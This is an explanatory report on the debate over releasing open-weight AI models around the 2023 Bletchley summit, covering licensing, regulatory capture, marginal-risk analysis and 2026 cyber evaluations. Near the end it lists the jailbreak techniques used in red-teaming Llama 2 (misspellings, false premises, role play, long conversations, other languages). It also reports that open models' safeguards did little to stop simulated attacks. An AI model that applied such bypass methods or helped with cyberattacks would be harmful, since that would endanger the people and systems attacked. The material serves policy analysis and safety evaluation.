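### What the proposals meant for open models

In May 2023, Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that he wanted intense licensing only above a certain threshold, with at most lighter rules for the small companies and open-source developers below it. The Economist claimed that month that the technology giants wanted regulation to hold back open-source competitors, but OpenAI's statements at the time do not support this for the open models that existed then.

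He offered two ways to draw the line. The easier was to set a threshold of computing power, which regulators could move as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred the more accurate way, which was to list dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone create a new biological agent or manipulating people's beliefs. A less capable model would fall outside the regime whether or not its developer published the weights.

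In *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI's founders said it was important to let companies and open-source projects develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". They thought the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies. Llama 2 was weaker than GPT-4, so any threshold that exempted GPT-4 would also have exempted Llama 2.

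Above the threshold, however, the exemption ends, and the same rule would treat open and closed developers very differently. OpenAI wanted an authority that could place restrictions on "degrees of deployment and levels of security". A closed lab can comply by turning away some customers and guarding its servers, but a developer that publishes its weights can do neither. The founders did not propose banning open release, but it is hard to see how anyone could have released a model's weights while obeying such restrictions.

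The data centre licences Microsoft proposed could have had a similar effect. If the law allowed powerful models to run only in licensed data centres, nobody could lawfully download one and run it on their own machine.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) was the fullest treatment of the subject. Of its 24 authors, four listed an affiliation with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind and one with Microsoft, and another did the work as a contractor for OpenAI. The rest worked mostly at universities, think tanks and research institutes, and none listed Meta, Mistral AI, Hugging Face or EleutherAI. Three of the six lead authors came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The paper states that its authors do not necessarily endorse every claim and that their employers do not necessarily endorse any. It is therefore good evidence of what some people inside the closed labs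 were considering, but not of company policy.

Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to develop safety standards, require information from developers and make sure they complied. They discussed voluntary certification, a regulator with the power to punish breaches, and requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely. They also raised the possibility of requiring a licence to develop one, because somebody might steal a dangerous model before its release. They thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities and could be excessive for the models of 2023.

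They called open-sourcing "an important public good" because it lowers costs and lets academics study large models. But they compared the most capable models to newly discovered security flaws, which researchers keep quiet until the affected company has released a fix. They wrote that it might likewise be prudent not to open-source dangerous capabilities until someone could show that doing so was safe. They also wanted developers to be able to withdraw a model quickly, and suggested withholding the weights as one way to keep that ability.

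An appendix went further, suggesting minimal requirements for open-sourcing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power set as the threshold for a licence. This was a possible solution to a loophole in which a developer trains a model to just below the threshold and publishes it, and someone else then trains it past the threshold. The requirements would have applied to open models that were too small to need a licence, while closed models of the same size stayed exempt. The appendix discussed the idea only briefly and did not say what the requirements would be, but it is the nearest thing in these documents to what LeCun feared.

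The bluntest demand in the paper came from Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, an American research organisation, rather than from a lab. Quoted in a footnote, he called for a licensing regime and complained that developers were open-sourcing models that other people could misuse. "I think we need to prevent that," he said. Altman did not ask the senators to prevent such releases.

### What a fixed cost does to three developers

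The critics also feared the cost of licensing, which could hurt open developers even if a regulator never refused a licence. How much it hurt them would depend on the details of the rule.

Suppose a government requires every developer to pay $2 million for a safety evaluation of each new model, whatever the model's size. A large closed lab spends $200 million on computing power to train its next model. A start-up spends $5 million, and a volunteer group that plans to give its model's weights away spends $100,000, most of it from donations.

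The charge adds 1% to the lab's bill and 40% to the start-up's. For the volunteers, it is 20 times the cost of training the model. The lab can recover the money from its customers. If it has 100 million of them, that comes to two cents each. The volunteers have nothing to sell, so they would have to give up or find a sponsor, and the most likely sponsors are large technology companies.

The burden of licensing also depends on what counts as a model. Meta released the first LLaMA in four sizes, so a strict regulator could have charged it four fees. People who download open weights often fine-tune them and publish the result. If each of these versions counted as a new model, almost nobody could afford to share one. This would burden open developers much more than closed ones, because outsiders cannot publish their own versions of a model whose weights they do not have.

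A threshold changes the result completely. Anderljung and colleagues suggested exempting any model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps in training. They estimated that 10²⁶ operations would cost around $100 million or more in computing power alone. At that rate, only the lab in the example exceeds the threshold, with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, while the start-up uses 5 × 10²⁴ and the volunteers 10²³.

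| Developer | Computing cost | $2 million as a share of it | Pays with a threshold of 10²⁶? | Pays if open releases count from 10²⁴? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large closed lab | $200 million | 1% | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up | $5 million | 40% | No | Only if it publishes the weights |
| Volunteer group | $100,000 | 2,000% | No | No |

Under the simple threshold, only the lab pays. As Anderljung and colleagues pointed out, computing power is so expensive that a developer who crosses the threshold can probably afford to comply. A start-up that reached it would already have found $100 million, so a 2% charge is unlikely to keep it out of the market.

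The last column shows what happens if the government also closes the loophole for open models, using a limit one hundred times lower. The start-up now pays $2 million if it publishes its weights and nothing if it keeps them secret. A rule like this would push small companies towards closed models even if the officials who wrote it did not intend to favour anyone. Llama 2 would still have fallen just under the limit. Its largest version had 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 2 trillion fragments of text, which works out to a little over 8 × 10²³ operations by a common rule of thumb.

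A fixed threshold also lets through increasingly capable models as methods improve, because developers can get the same capabilities from less computing power. Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering the threshold over time, but each reduction extends the rules to developers with less money. They also suggested that governments subsidise smaller organisations, which would help the start-up in the example more directly.

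Critics objected to the threshold itself. President Biden had set it at 10²⁶ operations in an executive order two days before the summit, although the order required developers above the threshold only to report to the government, not to ask permission. In Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, the technology journalist Casey Newton wrote that critics considered the threshold arbitrary and thought the world would be poorer if governments had set similar limits on earlier technologies. The first objection is fair, since nobody could say that a model became dangerous at exactly that point. But a threshold also protects small developers, and without one the regulator must either examine everybody or decide case by case.

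Meta could easily have paid for an evaluation of any model it trained. Its problem would have been a licence condition that no open-weight developer can meet however much it spends, such as being able to withdraw a model after release. The risk that costs entrench incumbents falls mainly on start-ups and volunteers. A well-placed threshold removes most of that risk, but it doesn't help a rich company that wants to publish a frontier model.

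### The companies' access to the summit

The closed labs were well placed to influence the British government. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the government had invited DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI to work with its Frontier AI Taskforce, the team that became the AI Safety Institute, according to Byline Times' *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government’s AI Summit*.

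About two weeks before the summit, officials would not tell The Citizens, a non-profit group, who was coming. They said it was normal not to confirm attendees so early. Byline Times complained that campaigners seemed to have a small part on the first day and none on the second, though some did attend the second day.

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft formed an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023. O'Brien (2023), in *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft*, listed the four companies as members and noted that they included LeCun's three targets. The UK's list of attendees included the Forum as well as its members, so the companies were represented both individually and through the Forum. Meta and IBM did not launch their rival group, the AI Alliance, until 5 December, a month after Bletchley.

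Such access gives companies a chance to shape an agenda, but it does not show what they asked for. LeCun cited no meeting, letter or draft in which a closed lab had asked British officials for licensing or limits on open models. The UK's notes on the roundtables do not name the person who suggested "gates" before deployment. The public record does not include what the companies told officials in private, so nobody can rule out that they lobbied for licences.

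If OpenAI and Microsoft were trying to steer the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, towards licensing, his public statements suggest they had made little progress. On 26 October, six days before the summit, he said in a speech that the UK would not rush to regulate AI. Newton, relying on the Washington Post, wrote that Sunak talked up the risk to humanity's existence but had so far taken a light-touch, business-friendly approach.

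LeCun thought the companies would use talk of catastrophe to obtain regulation, but some other critics of their influence feared they would use it to avoid regulation. Abigail Burke of the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, told Byline Times that technology companies had a vested interest in moving the discussion to the "theoretical future", away from the harm their products were already causing. Both fears could be partly right, since a company might welcome a distant licensing regime if it also postponed tighter privacy rules. But a company's influence over the agenda would not by itself show which result it wanted.

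### Influence and capture

People in this dispute often used "regulatory capture" to mean that large companies had influence with government. Researchers who study capture define it more narrowly. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a paper by Wei, Ezell and colleagues for a 2024 conference on AI and ethics, defines it as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Under this definition, it is not capture if companies persuade a government to do something useful, or if a government makes a bad rule without their help.

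By this definition, nobody could have captured AI policy at Bletchley unless the summit produced a harmful policy. LeCun made the more careful claim that the companies were *attempting* capture, but this still assumes that licensing would be bad for the public, which was what the two sides disagreed about. If some future models are too dangerous to release, a rule that keeps their weights private protects people even if OpenAI makes money from it.

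In early 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts on AI policy, mostly about the United States. None of the interviewees worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most did not think that industry had captured American policy, though many worried about how much influence it had. Experts named agenda-setting in 15 of the interviews, more than any other method of industry influence. For example, companies hold workshops for officials and frame which risks are worth discussing.

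The closed labs' most plausible influence on Bletchley was through the term "frontier AI". Their researchers helped popularise it in July 2023, four of the companies put "frontier" in the name of their group that month, and the UK built the summit around the term in September. But academics and think tanks also used it, and the UK had its own reasons to be interested in the most capable models.

The interviews also give LeCun's theory only limited support. Most of the experts feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition. One of them, an economist, said that barriers to entry were irrelevant "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", since training already cost so much that a licence would hardly keep anyone else out. According to the paper, many companies that supported regulation in public were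 also much less supportive in private, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they were secretly campaigning for licences.

One of the experts, a former congressional staffer, said large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they don't have to spend more while their competitors have to catch up. This motive fits the critics' suspicions better.

Wei and colleagues also questioned the sincerity of companies that allege capture when the allegation seems to serve their own interests. Their examples included statements by LeCun, Andreessen and OpenUK, along with the May hearing at which Altman testified. Open developers were lobbying too. Two interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded Mistral AI and then pressed for a provision in the European Union's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. IBM,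 which accused its rivals of "a classic regulatory capture approach" when it launched the AI Alliance with Meta, had competed with Microsoft over open-source software since the 1990s. A commercial interest does not make any of these people wrong, but it means their accusations need evidence as much as the closed labs' warnings do.

During the summit, Newton argued that not every safety rule is regulatory capture, and that some challengers to the largest companies were also asking governments to step in. So a large company's acceptance of a rule is a poor test of whether the rule is corrupt. A big restaurant chain may welcome hygiene inspections because its kitchens are clean and its smaller rivals' are not, but the inspections can still prevent food poisoning.

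He illustrated the other side with an analogy he admitted was too glib. If someone had just invented the hammer, a government could make every buyer get a licence, or it could let anyone have one and punish people who hit each other. The second policy plainly works better for hammers because everybody knows what a hammer can do. But Anderljung and colleagues based much of their case for regulation on the fact that developers often discover what a model can do only after releasing it.

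OpenAI's later conduct complicates the question of motive. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he warned against ill-considered rules that would slow American AI down, Fortune (2025) reported. More recently, OpenAI has said that the United States needs both open and closed models and that federal rules should not entrench incumbents. In June 2026 Anthropic asked for a regime in which the government could block a model's deployment, while the evaluator in OpenAI's plan had no such power, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. OpenAI's loss of interest in licences is hard to explain if it had wanted them in 2023 only to protect its lead, since its competitors were catching up, and harder still if it had wanted them because powerful models would be dangerous, since the models had become more powerful.

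## What was the safety argument against releasing model weights?

Whether publishing the weights of a powerful model is dangerous doesn't depend on the motives of OpenAI or Microsoft, and some people who worked for neither company thought it could be. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made the fullest case for this view in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, published the same autumn as the summit. They came mostly from universities and think tanks, and none of them listed an AI developer as an employer, although Markus Anderljung and Anton Korinek had also co-written *Frontier AI Regulation* with people from the closed labs.

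### Misuse that nobody can undo

The argument starts with the harm people can do with a capable model. Seger and colleagues listed scams, propaganda, mass surveillance, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. They acknowledged that people can misuse closed models too. They were mainly concerned about "extreme risks", meaning significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society. One measure they cited was tens of thousands of deaths.

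The developer of a closed model can act against such misuse. Once the weights are public, however, people can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot see what they do with the model or take it back. Participants in one of the summit's roundtables also raised this point.

Finally, a model could be safe enough to offer through an API but not safe enough to publish, because publishing the weights requires stronger evidence of safety. A company can correct a misjudgment about a model behind an API, but it has to be right before it publishes the weights. It also has more to test. Seger and colleagues wanted developers to consider how somebody might alter the model after release, because a good result on the original may not hold for the altered version.

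Seger and colleagues thought that the need for skill and computers to run a powerful model gave only limited protection against misuse. They estimated that the largest version of Llama 2 cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, but at most six cents to run on a 750-word prompt. Some attacks might need only a handful of answers. An attacker looking for a way into a power grid, for example, may need to find just one serious flaw.

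They also answered the claim, made by Mozilla's signatories, that openness makes technology safer. They used questions from Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, two researchers who had studied when publishing a discovery helps attackers more than defenders. The questions were whether attackers would have found the discovery anyway, whether they can use it, how many people will help to find a fix, how good the fix will be, and how easily it will spread.

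For ordinary software, there is usually a good case for publishing flaws, because attackers can often find them on their own, patches tend to fix them completely, and automatic updates deliver the patches. With AI models, researchers often can't tell what is causing a problem, and their fixes are partial. Users also have less reason to install these fixes, because a safety update usually stops the model from doing something it used to do, whereas a software patch protects the person who installs it. The people who most want to misuse the model will keep the old version.

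Seger and colleagues called this conclusion tentative and expected the balance to vary from model to model. Their argument is still better than Geoffrey Hinton's comparison with nuclear weapons, because it explains why the good record of open-source software might not carry over to model weights.

### Substitutes for open release

Their recommendation was narrower than much of the online argument. They thought some highly capable models would be too risky to publish, "at least initially", but might become safe to publish later, as society got better at defending itself. They accepted that openness had so far done more good than harm for most software and AI, and that the models of 2023 were arguably not yet capable enough to pose extreme risks. But they thought it prudent to assume that the next generation might be. They quoted Anthropic's view that the help models gave to someone misusing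 biology was "likely small today" but could become serious within two to three years.

They avoided the word "frontier" on purpose, because a model that has fallen behind the frontier can be just as dangerous as before.

Much of their paper is about how to get the benefits of openness in other ways:

- A developer can release a model in stages behind an API, starting with a smaller version, and watch how people use each one before offering the next.
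- Outside auditors can test a model before release, as the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group, did with GPT-4.
- Vetted researchers can download the weights privately, or use a special API that lets them alter the model and see more of how it works.
- Members of the public can earn rewards for reporting safety failures.

None of these fully replaces open release, as Seger and colleagues acknowledged. A private copy can leak, as LLaMA's weights did. A developer can choose a friendly auditor. When OpenAI tried rewards for ChatGPT, the more than 1,500 submissions revealed few problems that its testers had not already noticed. Researchers who depend on a company's permission may study only what the company lets them see. Seger and colleagues suggested that an independent body decide who gets access, and thought the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce might do this.

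They conceded that some safety research needs the weights, and that the APIs of the time often gave researchers too little information about the underlying model. They also thought open models were especially good for finding new applications because so many people could experiment with them. They were more doubtful that openness would spread power. Training a leading model would still cost more than most people could afford, and a large company could strengthen its position by absorbing outsiders' improvements to its open model.

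This criticism applies to Meta, but it doesn't resolve LeCun's worry about a few companies controlling AI. If the most capable models are available only by permission, someone has to decide who gets it. Seger and colleagues proposed democratic oversight of the companies and warned against regulatory capture. They also listed licensing among the ways governments could enforce safety measures when the stakes were high enough, so critics had some reason to fear that the safety argument would lead to licensing.

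### The marginal-risk test

The main response to this argument was to ask what harm open models add to what people can already do. Peter Cihon of GitHub raised this question at the AI Fringe during the week of the summit. In December 2023, a Stanford policy brief called for judging open models against closed models or existing technologies, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), an account of a meeting at Columbia University.

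*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method for answering the question. Cihon was one of the 25 authors. Others worked for Meta, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Mozilla's AI company, so several had a stake in the answer, though many were academics.

They used biological weapons to illustrate why a comparison is needed. A language model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can the internet. They cited two studies from early 2024 in which language models did not significantly increase people's access to the information needed for an attack, compared with the internet. Information might also not be the main obstacle to such an attack.

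Their test has six steps. They worked through it for the use of AI to find flaws in software, which an attacker could exploit and a defender could repair:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here they might be lone hackers, small groups or governments.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers have had automated tools for finding flaws for years, some of them free. They also need only one flaw that works, while defenders have to worry about all of them.
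3. Describe the existing defences. Companies check their own software with the same kinds of tools, pay outsiders who report flaws, and use several layers of protection so that one failure does not expose everything.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which a malicious user had successfully automated the search for flaws with an open model. Criminals advertised such tools, but it was unclear whether open models were behind them.
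5. Ask how easily people could defend against any added risk. Defenders can use AI to search for flaws too, and they have better access to their own systems than an attacker does.
6. State the assumptions. Here the conclusion depends on defenders continuing to have better tools and actually using them, and on more capable models not tipping the balance towards attackers.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low at the time, but the size of the risk depends on what an open model is compared with. Someone with only a search engine can find free tools and instructions but needs the skill to use them. An open model adds danger beyond a search engine to the extent that it replaces that skill.

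A closed model of the same ability could replace the same skill, so the comparison depends on whether its developer would have caught the attacker. Kapoor and colleagues doubted that it reliably would. Security staff routinely look for flaws too, so a developer cannot easily tell from a request who means harm. If that doubt is justified, open release adds less risk than the labels "monitored" and "unmonitored" suggest. It still adds some, because even an unreliable monitor catches a few people and may deter others.

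The test sometimes counts against openness. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk when they applied it to fake sexual images of real people. Open image models had made such pictures much easier for non-experts to create and had already caused clear harm, which was hard to defend against.

Kapoor and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They judged that one of the seven, by Seger and colleagues, gave no evidence of marginal risk from cyberattacks. They said that a gap like this did not make a study wrong, only insufficient to show that open models increased the danger. The lack of evidence also did not show that the models were safe.

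They acknowledged that the method does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks, so it is not enough on its own to decide whether a developer should release a model. They also acknowledged that it does not cover dangers nobody has thought of yet. They left out scenarios in which AI takes over, so they did not address the fear of losing control of AI, which was half of the UK's reason for holding the summit.

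The baseline also moves with each release. If each new model is compared with what is already available, a developer could publish ten in a row, each a little more dangerous than the last, and pass every time, although the tenth was far more dangerous than the first. Measuring every model against a fixed starting point would avoid this, but it would be a poorer measure of the danger added by the latest release.

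### Why the facts about 2023 did not settle it

The two groups of researchers agreed on a good deal, and neither wanted to take Llama 2 off the internet. Seger and colleagues thought the models of 2023 were probably not capable enough for the most extreme harms. Kapoor and colleagues thought the evidence of added risk was weak for several kinds of misuse, but expected the risk to change as models improved.

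While the evidence was missing, Kapoor and colleagues wanted more research, and thought governments could consider further measures if it showed a significant marginal risk. Seger and colleagues wanted developers to assess the risk before releasing a highly capable model, because nobody could reverse the release. LeCun and Bengio disagreed about the burden of proof in much the same way.

Even people who agree about the burden of proof can reach opposite conclusions if their forecasts differ slightly. Suppose two researchers both believe that publishing a new model's weights, rather than offering an API, would bring an extra $100 million of benefits a year for five years. They also agree that if the model turned out to be dangerous, it would cause $10 billion of damage a year. The developer could shut off an API after the first year, but published copies would go on causing damage for all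 five.

Publication therefore brings $500 million in benefits and, in the bad case, four more years of damage, totaling $40 billion. A researcher who thinks the chance of the bad case is 2% expects $800 million of additional damage and would keep the weights private, while one who thinks it is 1% expects $400 million and would publish them. They could disagree about this model even if they agreed about every existing one, and they couldn't settle the disagreement by experimenting with Llama 2.

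The example leaves out a lot, including that keeping weights private also has harms that are hard to reverse, such as a market dominated by two or three companies. But it shows how advocates of openness could be right about the models of 2023 without having answered concerns about later ones.

### How close open-weight models had come by 2026

Several of the arguments depended on how far open models would stay behind closed ones. The UK's Annex A reported that most experts did not expect open models to catch up with those of the leading laboratories. By 2026 open models were still behind, but only by months.

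Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated the lag in May 2026 by combining the results of many benchmarks into one score. The British institute launched at Bletchley, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), measured only cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July. Epoch AI made its own cyber estimate in October, which appears in *Open-weight models*.

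| Measured by | Abilities | Period | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Cyber | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cyber | Models tested by July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

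These figures do not show a steady trend. AISI found that the gap in cyber had narrowed, while Epoch AI found that the general gap had grown slightly. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said only that this gap was less than a year, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put it at four to eight months, based on data from other organisations.

The estimated lag also depends on the method. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the latest date on which no closed model was clearly better. It counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of repeated statistical samples, which is a generous standard. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew from four months to six.

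Epoch AI also thought it might be underestimating the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise the public scores, and closed labs do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Even doubled, Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would be well under a year.

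Meanwhile, open models had become far more capable in absolute terms. On Epoch AI's index, the largest version of Llama 2 scores about 113 and the GPT-4 of March 2023 about 126. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores about 152. Because better closed models existed, it was not a frontier model by the UK's definition, but it was much more capable than the best model available at the time of the summit. This supports Seger and colleagues' decision to avoid the word "frontier".

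### What the cyber tests found

AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks. The tasks ranged from ones that a person with some technical background could do to ones that need ten years' experience in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

In a longer test, the models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed Anthropic model nearly seven months older. The open models' safeguards did little to hinder the attempts. A full-length attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, compared with an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and just over $1 for DeepSeek V4-Pro at their developers' advertised prices.

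AISI warned against reading too much into the results. The simulated networks had no active defenders and lacked many of the protections of a well-run real network. When a model got stuck, the testers could not tell whether it lacked cyber skills or had lost track of a long task. AISI had not tried hard to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It also drew no conclusions about other dangers, such as biological weapons.

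AISI also did not expect the lag to stay the same. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in cyber capability that AISI had measured, and AISI did not know whether open models would repeat them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when AISI and its American counterpart later tested Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but was far behind the leading American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with these tasks.

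### The 2023 claims in light of this

The tests strengthen the case that Seger and colleagues made about later models. Skills that matter to attackers reached open models within about three years, and the models' safeguards did little to restrict those skills. But the tests measured only what models can do, so they do not show that open models have caused the extreme harm that Seger and colleagues feared.

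The argument that AI is too limited to worry about is harder to defend for a model that can work through the early stages of a simulated break-in, even if that model is nowhere near human-level intelligence. LeCun told the Financial Times in 2023 that existing models could not plan, which may have been true enough at the time.

On this evidence, the marginal-risk test is a fairly good method, but its 2024 conclusion about cyber risk needs to be re-examined. Kapoor and colleagues had assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. The lag of several months between closed and open models partly supports this assumption, because defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before equally capable open models appear. AISI likewise described the lag as time to prepare. But it helps only organisations that have access to the closed models and act quickly,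 and a hospital or a small town may do neither.

AISI gave some support to Mozilla's claim that openness improves safety, noting that certain kinds of safety research, including some by its own staff, require the weights. It stated just as clearly that nobody can reverse a release, so both points from the 2023 debate still stand.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led, found that misuse was harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, according to *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary from the International Institute for Sustainable Development. The report did not call on governments to restrict such models, and it made no specific policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

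*Beyond the Binary* reported that developers still had no commonly adopted standards for releasing advanced open models in early 2026. Kapoor and colleagues had asked for open models to be compared with existing tools and closed models, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reported that most evaluations still did not do this systematically. Even a good comparison at release would not settle how much risk a model poses, because people can keep modifying it for years.

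## What did Meta and other open-weight developers do at the summit?

Besides Meta, the UK government's final list of confirmed attendees at Bletchley includes the open-weight developers Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Stability AI, EleutherAI and Databricks, an American data company that had released its own open language model, Dolly, that spring. These six were a minority of the 40 names in the industry section of the list. The Mozilla Foundation also attended as a civil society group, so some of the sharpest critics of the summit's agenda could make their case inside it.

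OpenUK and the Open Source Initiative, which speak for open-source software in general, are not on the UK's list of participating organisations. Amanda Brock of OpenUK made her argument at the AI Fringe instead. The people defending openness at Bletchley therefore came mostly from organisations with models to release or host. The list names only organisations, so it doesn't show how many seats each one had or which roundtables its staff joined.

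Participants told Politico that they had discussed the open-source question heavily, according to the newsletter that OpenUK reproduced. Politico put Meta, EleutherAI and Stability AI in one camp and OpenAI and Anthropic in the other. Resources differed widely within the open camp. Meta could pay for any safety test a government might require, while EleutherAI was a small non-profit. Meta and Mistral AI were the only open-weight developers that took part on the second day, when governments and companies met to discuss testing.

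### What Clegg and LeCun said

Meta sent its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg. LeCun had spent the two weeks before the summit accusing rival companies of seeking regulatory capture. Clegg knew the hosts well because he had been Britain's deputy prime minister from 2010 to 2015.

Clegg's most quoted remark that week came at an event in London before the summit, where he called fears about AI a "moral panic" and recalled earlier ones over video games, radio, the bicycle and the internet (Hogg, 2023, *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*). He also complained of a "Dutch auction" in which people tried to outdo each other with outlandish theories of how AI could go wrong. As evidence, he said people had predicted ten years earlier that self-driving vehicles would have replaced every truck driver by now, yet the United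 States was short of truck drivers.

The forecast about truck drivers is a good reason to distrust anyone who puts a date on what AI will do, but a weaker reason to dismiss a danger altogether, because a forecast can be wrong about the timing and right about the direction. The comparison with video games involves a different kind of worry. People feared that games would corrupt the players, while the UK called the summit partly because it feared that someone might use a model to help with a biological or cyber attack. Testers can check whether a model can give that kind of help, but they can't learn the answer from the history of moral panics.

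In July, Clegg had told the BBC that existing language models were "quite stupid" and far from being able to develop autonomy. Like LeCun's remarks to the Financial Times, his comment was about the models of 2023, not future ones.

Clegg was more diplomatic on the morning the summit opened, calling it a "worthwhile endeavour" on BBC Radio 4, according to LBC's *AI could be used to interfere with 2024 elections, Nick Clegg warns* (2023). He worried that "speculative, sometimes somewhat futuristic predictions" might crowd out more immediate problems. His main example was the risk that people would use AI to interfere with elections in 2024, when the US would elect a president and the UK also expected to vote. He said governments and companies needed to work together on this "right now".

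Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told the BBC that Clegg was "absolutely right" to raise elections and that participants would discuss them that day. But he said the government also had to be mindful of longer-term risks. In public, the government and Meta disagreed more about which risks to emphasize than about whether the summit should happen.

Clegg also told the BBC that it made more sense to regulate the "use cases" of AI than to micromanage the technology through legislation. Peter Cihon of GitHub made a similar case at the AI Fringe. This approach would suit Meta as a publisher of weights, because if a company built a hiring tool on Llama 2, the legal duties would fall on that company. Meta would still face regulation for the AI it puts into its own products, which billions of people use.

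Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day and described it in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He saw a "very polite but fundamental disagreement" between people who feared extinction, optimists about the technology, and people like himself who saw a series of separate and manageable security problems. He wrote that Meta turned up "in force" for the optimists, with LeCun making the scientific case and Clegg the political one. Martin said his own group probably leaned towards the optimists.

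The UK's notes on the roundtables do not attribute remarks to speakers, so accounts like Martin's are the best evidence of LeCun's part in the discussions. Martin's account suggests that LeCun argued about the science at Bletchley, but it does not show whether he repeated his accusations about lobbying to the people he had accused.

Martin also gave a better version of Clegg's complaint about crowding out. Ten or twenty years earlier, he wrote, governments had worried in good faith about a "Cyber 9/11", a threat that turned out to be almost non-existent. Meanwhile they paid too little attention to ordinary software flaws, which let criminals and foreign states steal data on an industrial scale. Officials had spent their limited effort on the wrong danger. The example shows that even sensible preparation for a catastrophe takes effort away from other problems, though it doesn't show that officials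 were making the same mistake about AI. Martin thought that even the wildest optimist would accept some monitoring of existential risk, and that the real question was how much effort to put into it.

### Meta's written answer to the UK

Before the summit, the UK asked leading AI companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas, including managing risk as models became more capable, securing weights, preventing misuse and controlling training data. The government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published on 27 October, collected answers from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the seven, only Meta had built its language model strategy around releasing the weights.

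Meta's answer was far more conciliatory than LeCun's posts of the same week, and it did not mention regulatory capture, licensing or extinction. Meta said that in July it had joined other companies in making voluntary commitments to the White House, which it thought struck "a reasonable balance" between current concerns and possible future risks. It said it was excited to discuss at the summit what the next generation of AI might require.

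Most of the answer describes what Meta had done for Llama 2. Employees, contractors and outside firms had "red-teamed" the model, deliberately trying to make it misbehave. They asked it about crimes such as human trafficking, about controlled substances, and about medical and financial matters where bad advice could hurt someone. They tried to get past its safeguards with misspellings, false premises, role play, long conversations and languages other than English. Meta then fine-tuned the model to respond more safely.

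Meta wrote very little about the danger that most concerned the UK, which was that AI models could help people produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. It had run specific tests of its own models for this and wrote that the findings "were marginal and were mitigated". It gave no figures, did not describe the tests and did not say who had carried them out.

That phrase could mean that Llama 2 had almost no useful knowledge about weapons, or that it had some but was trained to withhold it. The first reading is much more reassuring for an open-weight model, because a downloader can undo that training with more fine-tuning but can't recover knowledge that was never there. The word "marginal" points to the first reading, but "mitigated" implies that there was at least something to withhold.

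Meta also submitted its model to the DEF CON hacking convention in Las Vegas, where more than 2,500 hackers tested models from several companies. This was the most open test that Meta described. It took place in August, after Meta had published Llama 2's weights on 18 July, so the hackers' findings could only have helped Meta improve a later version.

After release, Meta relied on people to report problems, through separate channels for faults in the model, harmful output, security bugs and licence violations. These channels could work well for honest developers who notice something wrong, but they are unlikely to catch someone who uses the model for fraud on a private computer.

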